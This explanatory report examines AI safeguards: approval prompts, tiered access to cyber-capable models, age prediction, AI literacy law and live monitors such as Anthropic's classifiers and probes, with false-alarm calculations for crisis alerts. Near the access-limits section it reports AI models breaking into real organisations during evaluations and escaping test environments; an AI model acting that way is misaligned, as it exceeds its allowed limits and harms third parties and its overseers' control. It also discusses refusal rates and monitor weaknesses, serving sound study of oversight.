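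A warning that AI makes mistakes also tells many users something they already know. Many participants in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues said they checked answers for that reason. One participant reported carefully verifying everything through web searches and feeling very confident in the results, but got 50% right, no better than guessing. A warning can make people want to check an answer without making them able to. Teaching people more about the system isn't a reliable fix either, since the beginners who learned how a writing assistant works accepted more of its flawed suggestions.

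Another proposal is to make chatbots sound less like people. Ibrahim and colleagues' review of overreliance lists human-like language as one of the causes, including expressions of empathy and an expert's confident tone. This is plausible, but there is little evidence on what happens when designers remove these features. The four-week ChatGPT trial compared a neutral voice with a more expressive one, with mixed results.

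A strict ban on human-like language might even remove a useful phrase, "I'm not sure", which was the one that worked in the experiment by Kim and colleagues and didn't make the system seem more human to the people who saw it. The evidence against flattery is much stronger than the evidence against warmth or the word "I". A chatbot could stop agreeing with everything and still be pleasant to talk to.

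### Approving actions

These designs try to help people judge an answer. When a chatbot takes actions, the user may have to judge a command before it runs, because deleting a folder or sending an email can be hard to undo. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt.

The most detailed public figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the tool by default asked for approval before every file change and every command. Users could turn the prompts off at their own risk. Those who left them on could face many interruptions, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

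Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe and deserve approval, so a test with dangerous commands is better evidence of carelessness. In one such test, described by Hyrax, Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

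According to Hightower (2026), Anthropic used these results to justify a new default that took effect on 14 August 2026. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans now start in auto mode, where software approves or blocks most actions without asking the user. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it also reports that business customers get more done in auto mode. The classifier still let 116 dangerous commands through, and judging its catch rate also requires knowing how often it blocks harmless ones. But people performed so poorly that the old prompts would be hard to defend as the main protection.

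Hyrax reports that users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposed, and infers that people read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different, not because they see a danger. Still, a plan appears once per task and is mostly in ordinary language, so it gives an untrained user a better chance to object than fifty separate commands do.

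### New and experienced users

Before the default changed, Anthropic studied how people supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. According to notes on the study on the site jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

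People who approve more of Claude's actions automatically also interrupt it more, because they have to step in when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as doing roughly this. Users who approve each step have less reason to interrupt, since they can stop Claude by refusing.

The figures don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes, since nobody knows how many problems each group missed. In a passage republished in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic also points out that users had to switch automatic approval on, so part of the change may have come from users adjusting the product to a preference they already had.

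Since August, new users on the affected plans have started without most of the prompts. According to Anthropic's figures, the classifier protects them far more than their own responses to those prompts would. But they also miss a period of watching individual steps, which may be how experienced users learned what normal behaviour looks like and when to interrupt.

### Approving what you can't read

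All of this concerns a tool built mainly for programmers, who can read the commands if they try. A person with no technical training might ask an agent to free up space on a laptop and get a line of code that would delete a folder of family photographs, with buttons to approve or reject it. They might not be able to tell what the code would do.

Rismani and colleagues describe oversight as the ability to notice, question and intervene when a system's output may be wrong. This person can intervene by pressing the button that stops the deletion, but they can't notice the problem from the code and don't know enough to ask a good question about it. The provider has a record of their permission, but it is hard to call that oversight. If they refuse everything they don't understand, the agent becomes useless to them, so they will probably press yes.

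It would help to show the consequence instead of the command, for example that the action will permanently delete 2,140 photographs. Payments are easier to supervise because their consequence is an amount paid to a named shop, which most people can judge. OpenAI's dots ask for confirmation before each payment.

But if the model writes the description, the user is relying on the model's account of its own action. A model that has misclassified the photographs as temporary files may describe them that way. Brooks had this problem when ChatGPT told him that it had reported his conversation. Ordinary software could give the user a separate check by counting the files or reading the amount directly from the command.

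Spending limits and an undo button would protect even someone who approves actions without reading the prompts. People should also notice prompts more if the interface shows them rarely, and only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. These are reasonable inferences from the Claude Code figures, but they need testing on people who don't program.

### Reminders and disclosure required by law

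Lawmakers have concentrated on telling people that they are talking to a machine and encouraging them to take breaks. California's companion chatbot law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. By default, they must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

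Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. This duty doesn't include break reminders. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft published for comment in December 2025 called for clear notice that the user was talking to an AI and a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use.

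Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI is easy to justify on grounds of honesty, because people have a strong interest in knowing whether a stranger in a chat window is human, whatever effect the knowledge has. The case for disclosure as protection against influence is much weaker. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, advice changed people's judgement just as much when they believed it came from an AI, and Weizenbaum's explanations of ELIZA had little effect either. People who open ChatGPT already know it is an AI, so a label tells them little.

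The nearest evidence on break reminders comes from research on social media and digital wellbeing. In studies cited by Chen and Gero, goal reminders, time limits and lockouts reduced distraction and mindless scrolling, though they often annoyed people. Chen and Gero considered long lockouts for their own chatbot experiment but dropped them, partly because they might feel like a punishment. A reminder is milder than a lockout and probably easier to ignore.

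Timed reminders are also poorly suited to the cases of serious harm. Brooks spent about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT, so a three-hour reminder could have appeared four times a day, but the Californian rule wouldn't have covered him because he was 47. A reminder to rest also wouldn't have shown him that his discovery was false. In the Habib case, the family describes a change over three months. Someone who chats for an hour each evening would never reach the three-hour limit.

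A break could still help some people by getting them to sleep or talk to someone else. Break reminders are easy to offer, so the weak evidence is a better reason to run a trial than to remove them. A trial would need to measure whether people stop chatting and how they are doing weeks later, because a reminder that users can dismiss may change nothing. Common Sense Media tested a different kind of reminder, which encouraged users to do their own homework. When the user could decline it, ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments.

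## Limits on who may use what

Interface changes usually apply to every user. A provider can also limit a model, or one of its functions, to certain people.

### What each limit tests

Providers and lawmakers have several kinds of limit to choose from:

| Limit | What the provider checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model or function from everyone | Nothing about the user | People who would have used it well lose it too |
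| Release to selected organisations | Who the organisation is and what work it plans | An employee may be careless, or a thief may steal an account |
| One model with different safeguards | Whether the account has approval, and what each request asks for | Safeguards may block harmless requests or miss harmful ones |
| Identity check | Whether people are who they claim to be | A real name reveals little about intentions or skill |
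| Age prediction | Whether the account's activity looks like a minor's | Some adults get the teen version and some teenagers the adult one |
| Required training | What the person has learned | People can pass a test and ignore the lesson |

Most of these limits can reduce deliberate misuse, but they do little about poor results. A doctor who doesn't know that chatbots can invent references would pass an identity check, and so would a man who doesn't think to mention his fever. Required training is the only limit aimed at what untrained users don't know, and the public can use ChatGPT and Claude without taking a course first.

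### From GPT-2 to trusted access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text, but held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. In what is known as a staged release, it published a small version first and larger ones in May and August, while it and outside researchers looked for misuse. The full model came out in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy.

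GPT-2's history does not show whether such caution is necessary, though people often cite it as proof that it isn't. The delay in releasing the model may have helped, or the model may never have been very dangerous.

Anyone could download GPT-2, so OpenAI couldn't take it back. With GPT-3, in 2020, the company kept the model on its own computers and let approved applicants send it requests, so it could still change the safeguards or close an account. Meta took a middle course with LLaMA in 2023, sending the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them online.

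Current programmes mostly follow the GPT-3 approach and add checks on the user. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. In April, OpenAI added more tiers for people willing to prove they defend computer systems for a living.

### One Claude model with two levels of safeguards

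On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it calls "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards" (quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*). Fable 5.1, the general release, blocks some high-risk work in cybersecurity and science. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. At launch, only certain US organisations in Anthropic's trusted access programmes could use it, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

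Anthropic had introduced this arrangement in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 would go first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

An ordinary user of Fable gets the same underlying model, so most requests should turn out the same. But TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* reported that when a request set off the safeguards, Fable 5 silently passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The older model's answer may be more useful than a refusal when the request is harmless, but a user who doesn't know about the switch could easily mistake that answer for the best that Anthropic offers.

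Anthropic said in June that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure includes the requests Anthropic meant to stop, so it isn't a false positive rate. It is also an average across very different users, so a microbiology student may trigger a safeguard every week even if someone who asks for recipes never does.

The two versions share a model, so anyone who gets round Fable's safeguards can use abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for approved organisations. Withholding the model altogether would avoid this, but people would also lose everything else they use Fable for.

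### GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. Subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), while only a small group of trusted testers had access to the strongest cyber functions. Ordinary users could ask for defensive work such as a security review of their own code, but OpenAI blocked them from creating exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system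 (Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*).

The plans on that list all cost money, and the great majority of ChatGPT's users don't pay, so price is probably the first limit most people meet. However, a subscription shows only that someone can pay for it.

Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions through Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, which absorbed the earlier trusted access scheme. It has two approved tiers. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders, for jobs such as analysing malicious software and checking that a repair works. Daybreak Red is for advanced work, including authorised attempts to break into a system. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed these conditions:

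| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
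| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

There is an exception for GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models, which refuse less for Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval.

Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. They go through a government ID check and the kind of identity check banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a hardware security key, a small device used at sign-in, so that a stolen password isn't enough to take over an approved account. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September for the key. A later help page, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, gives existing members until 1 October. Those who miss the deadline keep standard access to ChatGPT.

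Organisations applying for Daybreak may have to describe their security skills, the work they plan and the accounts they intend to use. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Approved users still get standard safeguards until an administrator enables Daybreak for them and it is switched on for the request. They may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers.

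Approval for Blue "trusted access" appears to add little for advanced requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of such requests, which included getting past a login and chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which is available only through Red, completed 95.0%. The test left out the everyday defensive jobs Blue is meant for, so Blue may still be worth having. But a freelance researcher who needs the advanced functions can't apply for Red, and on the newest models Blue approval alone leaves the standard safeguards in place.

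OpenAI released those newest models in November. GPT-6 Cyber went to a limited number of Red customers on 5 November. GPT-6.2 Astra and its lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol, followed for paying ChatGPT users, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Both reach the Critical level. In an internal test using recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

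Sol's score matters because OpenAI intends the model for everyday work. In 2019, the company could withhold the largest GPT-2 model and publish the smaller ones. That is much harder when the lighter model is nearly as good at breaking into a browser, so OpenAI now relies more on safeguards.

OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on GPT-6.2 and conceded that this hampers some legitimate research. It also said the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks. Their rules were easier to get around in early tests, so OpenAI adjusted their refusals. An ordinary subscriber in December 2026 can therefore use a more capable model than in September but get less help securing a website.

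### Guessing a user's age

Age limits affect far more people than Daybreak does. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists general topics of conversation. The model doesn't use faces or documents. If the prediction is uncertain or information is missing, the user gets the safer version for teenagers.

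That version reduces content such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, romantic role play and advice that promotes unhealthy dieting, and it has no adverts. An age prediction can override the date of birth someone gave when signing up, and the prediction can change later.

Suppose a 40-year-old secondary school teacher uses ChatGPT every afternoon to prepare lessons and quizzes. Her topics and hours might look like a pupil's. If OpenAI moves her account to the teen version, she gets an email and a prompt to verify her age, and she can keep using the account in the meantime. To appeal, she gives Persona, an outside company, a live selfie, a government ID, or both, depending on the country. Once Persona confirms she is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting her age.

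TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that ChatGPT had put some adults in the teen version and that some resented having to give up privacy to get out of it. These complaints don't show how common the mistake is.

OpenAI's two pages on age prediction give no error rates. The only public figure appears to come from a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by Sherwood News, that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The report was about a planned "adult mode", which OpenAI's council of mental health experts unanimously opposed. OpenAI has had time to improve the system since then, but in later tests for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, accounts registered as adults never switched to the teen version.

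The 12% error rate counts minors mistaken for adults but leaves out adults mistaken for minors. Among 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, the system would miss 12 minors and catch 88. If it also misjudged 5% of the 900 adults, it would put 45 adults in the teen version, making up about a third of its users. If OpenAI made the system more cautious, it might miss only 4 minors but misjudge 15% of adults, and the teen version would then hold 96 minors and 135 adults. The adult error rates here are invented, but reducing one kind of mistake in any such system increases the other, and it is hard to judge OpenAI's choice without both rates.

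Appeals correct only one kind of mistake, because the teacher has a reason to complain but a 15-year-old with the adult version may be happy with it. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky, who work on children's safety online, ask how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in. A prediction based on an account's history has very little data to use in a logged-out session.

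### What the limits gain and cost

Limiting access to a function reduces the number of people who can do damage with it, whether through malice or carelessness. OpenAI says Daybreak includes "thousands" of security professionals, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. The benefit depends on what everyone else could have done with the function, and the trials with novices found clearer uplift for tasks on a computer than for work in a laboratory. A criminal can have a valid passport and a job in IT, and OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its checks to stop all misuse.

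Limiting access also gives defenders time to find and fix flaws. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Cyber to find a serious flaw in Chrome's V8 engine and reported it to Google, which fixed it. With GPT-6 Cyber, the company found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and the browser's owners have patched them, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. These are OpenAI's claims about its own products. Patching the flaws is still a gain, but it would have helped less if attackers had received the same tools on the same day.

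Access limits may be effective only for a short time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. On that estimate, an open model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would appear around January 2027, and its users could remove the safeguards. The lag in hacking ability may differ from this general estimate.

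A four-month delay is long enough to repair a browser, though many people install updates late, but much too short to prepare hospitals for a new pathogen. The argument that a delay gives people time to prepare therefore seems stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, where a delay helps mainly if somebody can keep extending it.

The limits also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders met high refusal rates across frontier models. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers told TechCrunch that the restrictions on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers with unrestricted open-weight models. They have a point, since attackers don't have to apply for access to those models. But giving the full tool to everyone who claims to be a defender would also give it to attackers who make the same claim.

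Checks can also fail for no visible reason. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but still being turned down, and says the support team had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic's equivalent programme had accepted the same person at once. This is one person's account, and the cause may have been a software bug, but a legitimate applicant can do little about such a refusal. Defenders outside the United States couldn't use Mythos 5.1 at launch, although they run much of the same software as those inside it.

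Alex Goller, of the security company Illumio, called OpenAI's two tiers "a good first step" in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. The tiers at least let a company loosen restrictions for some people without loosening them for everyone.

Experts can lose control of AI models too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. OpenAI's models also escaped from internal test environments that summer and broke into part of a large online AI code repository, according to The Vanguard USA.

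Persona deletes an uploaded ID or selfie within seven days of an age check, and OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an estimate of the user's age. This is better than storing passport photographs, but a confirmed date of birth is then linked to an account that may also hold years of questions about health and marriage. Where the option is available, people who object to having their habits analysed to predict their age can instead verify it by showing their face or ID to another company.

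The case for limits on access is strongest when the function is narrow and dangerous, such as writing working exploits, and few ordinary users would miss it. The case gets weaker as the limits spread to general questions about security or biology, where most of the people turned away would have done no harm.

### Training and Article 4

None of these programmes ensures that an ordinary user understands the model. The closest thing to a legal training requirement is Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which covers AI literacy, the skills and knowledge to use AI systems sensibly.

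The original version required organisations to ensure that their staff, and others who used the systems on their behalf, had adequate AI competence. The EU rewrote it in 2026 as part of a wider package of amendments. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to make the requirement voluntary, the European Parliament wanted something stricter, and the final text falls between the two.

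The new version has been in force since 27 July 2026. Companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them must still take measures to support the AI literacy of their employees and others acting on their behalf. They no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

Article 4 imposes a duty on organisations, so it doesn't stop an untrained employee from opening a chatbot. A company could probably comply by offering a course that raises confidence more than skill, as the short lesson for engineering students seemed to do.

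The duty also leaves out most people who use chatbots. The Act defines deployers as those who use an AI system under their own authority, but excludes personal, non-professional use. A hospital that gives the doctor a chatbot for her work must support her AI literacy, but nobody has to do so when she uses one at home. Similarly, OpenAI must support the AI literacy of its own staff but doesn't have to train the man with the rash.

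Governments could go further and require everyone to pass a test before using a chatbot, as they do for driving. This would be much harder to justify than a driving test at the moment, because nobody has shown that a short course makes people reliably better at getting sound medical advice from a chatbot. It would also shut out people who read poorly or have little free time, some of whom have nobody else to ask. A short lesson before someone first lets an agent spend money or delete files would be easier to defend, since it could cover one function and let the user practise on a mock purchase.

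## Monitoring sessions while they run

Most access limits depend on who the user is, but someone with a verified identity and an approved account can still write something alarming. A live monitor checks users' messages and the model's replies during the conversation, which gives the provider a chance to respond before it ends.

### One message, several checks

Suppose a woman feels dizzy while scrubbing her bathroom and asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Her question is about poisonous gas, but a monitor designed to detect help with chemical weapons has to classify it as harmless. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of such a monitor, its Constitutional Classifiers, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

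*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The researchers started with a list of rules in ordinary language, which they call a constitution, about what the model may and may not help with. For example, it may explain the properties of household chemicals but may not help someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example requests and replies based on the rules. The researchers added translations, paraphrases and other variations, and trained two classifiers on the results.

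One classifier checks the woman's message. The other checks the reply as the model produces it. After each token, or piece of text, it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the reply. She doesn't have to wait for a check on the finished text, but the software can't take back what is already on her screen. In an early test, a software fault let people receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph, after the classifier had flagged a reply.

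A reply can look harmless to a classifier that doesn't have the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that judges the message and the reply together. They also added a probe, a small program that uses the internal numbers the model already computes to produce each token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from examples and adds up the results to get a single score. The researchers average this score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop a reply.

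The probe needs little computation of its own because it reuses what the model has already computed. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. This makes it practical for Anthropic to run a probe on every conversation. If the probe's score is high, the software passes the exchange to a separate classifier and combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight.

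In a month-long test on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. So about 99 in 100 of the exchanges the probe passed on would have continued as normal. The woman's question could easily be one of them, because the probe was more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests. Some people will still get round any monitor of this kind, although testers found only one serious weakness in this system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

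### Computing costs and refusals

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new version adds about 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, which it describes as an 87% drop in the refusal rate.

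The comparison that Cunningham and colleagues made between four designs gives a less dramatic picture of refusals:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

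The researchers' own version of the first design refused 0.073% of queries, so by this comparison the newest design cuts refusals by about a third, though it refuses slightly more than the two designs in between. The older figure of 0.38% came from a different set of classifiers. The newest design's main improvement is its lower cost, which matters because a provider that can't afford to check every conversation has to choose which ones to skip.

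The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, although Anthropic's summary refers to harmless queries. The figure therefore includes any refused queries that really did ask for help with a weapon, so the false positive rate may be lower. During the test, the classifiers only recorded what they would have done, so users had no refusals to complain about.

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends ten messages a day would get a refusal about once every 200 days. ChatGPT handles roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, so the same rate there would mean 1.25 million daily refusals. Most would probably go to people who ask about sensitive subjects, as with Fable 5's safeguards.

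Monitoring for weapons is also easier than monitoring for people in crisis. Instructions for making a weapon contain technical content that a rule can describe fairly precisely, but a person who is thinking about suicide may write only that they are tired of everything. Anthropic's low error rates therefore don't show how well a provider can find people in crisis.

### When no single message is alarming

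If a man asks a chatbot what time his old office closes on Fridays, nobody would flag that message by itself. But it deserves a closer look if he has spent the past week writing about what he would like to do to his former manager.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), such a pattern may appear only across several conversations, and the company's automated systems analyse users' behaviour as well as what they write.

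A simple way to detect a pattern across messages would be to add up their scores. Suppose a monitor gives each message between 0 and 10 points and flags anything above 7. Five messages that score 3 each would all pass, but their total of 15 could trigger a second alarm set at 12. Totals also rise when people write a lot, so a novelist who works on a thriller every evening would soon pass 12. Old points therefore have to fade, and the provider has to decide how fast. If they fade within a day, the monitor will miss a change that takes three months, like the one the Habib family describes.

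Scores are also useless if nothing acts on them in time. Fox News describes a teenager who died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot. Internal systems had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm, but the conversations continued. Former safety researchers said that earlier monitoring systems reviewed content only afterwards. The unconnected classifiers in the Brooks case had a similar problem.

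### What can follow a flag

Providers have a range of responses, from a refusal that only the user sees to a call to the police:

| Response | When it happens | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or stopped reply | A classifier's score passes the threshold | The user |
| Answer from another model | Safeguards in Claude Fable 5 block a request | Possibly nobody, since the switch was silent |
| Helpline number or advice to seek help | The user shows signs of distress | The user |
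| Warning, ended chat, suspension or ban | The user seems to have broken the provider's rules | The user, and sometimes a linked parent |
| Notice to a parent or chosen contact | Reviewers see a serious safety concern | The parent or contact |
| Report to police | Reviewers see an imminent and credible risk to others | The police |

The milder responses usually need no human involvement. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools check prompts, replies and uploaded files. If they find a problem, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and may also stop the user from sharing the chat.

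In more serious cases, OpenAI's trained reviewers look at the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending alerts to parents, but only to those who have linked their account to their teenager's. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) accepts that there will be false alarms and argues that alerting a parent is better than staying silent. In July 2026, OpenAI added an alert for when it bans a teenager's account over violent activity. An update to the Chinese version of the page, OpenAI's *家長控制簡介* (2025), says this alert isn't meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. Alerts about eating disorders followed in August.

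OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar alert for adults, sent to one person they choose. If automated monitoring finds a serious sign of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Reviewers then look at the case, with a target of under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, with advice on how to help but no transcript.

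Telling the user first is a good idea, because they may decide to call their friend before anyone else does. But users have to set up the feature beforehand, and the friend has to accept the invitation within a week. People with nobody to name can't use it, and they may be among those who most need it.

The coverage also has gaps. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, alerts about eating disorders apply only to ordinary chats. The feature that ends a conversation or suspends an account over violence doesn't cover voice conversations or the parts of ChatGPT that carry out longer tasks, Work and Codex. A teenager who speaks to ChatGPT instead of typing could get less protection without knowing it.

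### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, about 1.8 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users do. If a monitor caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 1.6 million people correctly and 12 million wrongly. Both error rates are hypothetical, because OpenAI hasn't published its own monitor's.

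| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1.8 million | About 1,198 million |
| Flagged | 1.62 million | About 12 million |
| Not flagged | 180,000 | About 1,186 million |

The monitor flags about 13.6 million people, but only 1.62 million of them (about 12%) are at risk, even though it leaves 99% of ordinary users unflagged.

If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, the work would take more than 1.1 million hours a week. For this one problem, OpenAI would need about 20,000 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week, or about 28,000 if each had two days off a week.

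Catching more of the people at risk hardly changes the share of flags that are correct. If the monitor caught 99% of them instead of 90%, the share would rise from 12% to 13%. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, the share would rise to 57%. But a provider that reduces wrong flags by raising the threshold will also miss more people at risk.

A second automated check helps more. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the false ones, about 2.1 million flags would remain, 71% of them correct, and about 3,000 reviewers on duty each day could handle them. However, the number of people missed would nearly double, to about 340,000. This calculation also assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both flag the same harmless messages, such as dark jokes, the second will remove few false flags. Cunningham and colleagues found that their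 probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, which is one reason the combination worked well.

OpenAI can respond to some flags without human review. Showing a helpline number takes only a few seconds of a wrongly flagged user's time, so it is a sensible response even when seven in eight flags are false. Messaging a parent should require much more certainty, and sending the police should require even more.

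Reviewing alerts for parents also takes less work than reviewing all users, because it covers only linked accounts. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said that full-time employees review all flagged content before notifying a parent, and that the company aims to alert the parent within an hour of the message. Josh Golin, head of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found it hard to imagine that OpenAI had hired enough people to do this thoroughly.

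### Testing the alerts to parents

Common Sense Media tested these alerts in its assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. In one experiment, testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, registered them to invented teenagers and linked each to a parent's account. They held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Each included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

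Alerts did arrive on accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from the account of a supposed 13-year-old. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged that 541 of them called for a crisis resource such as a helpline. The parent account received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of which called for a crisis resource. There were again two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the subject.

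A parent needs one timely alert about a crisis, not 541, so two alerts in 990 prompts doesn't mean that the monitor caught 0.2% of the danger. But the conversations continued after the post-launch alerts, and neither alert was repeated. The alerts also didn't include the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether it was still happening or had ended that morning.

Common Sense Media showed OpenAI a draft before publication. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it has since added this requirement to its help pages. When the testers checked, some of their new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The testers stood by their interpretation, but the accounts linked for less time than that can't count as failures of the feature as OpenAI describes it. The delay is still a problem, because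 a parent who links accounts during a crisis may get no alerts for the first few hours, when they are probably most needed.

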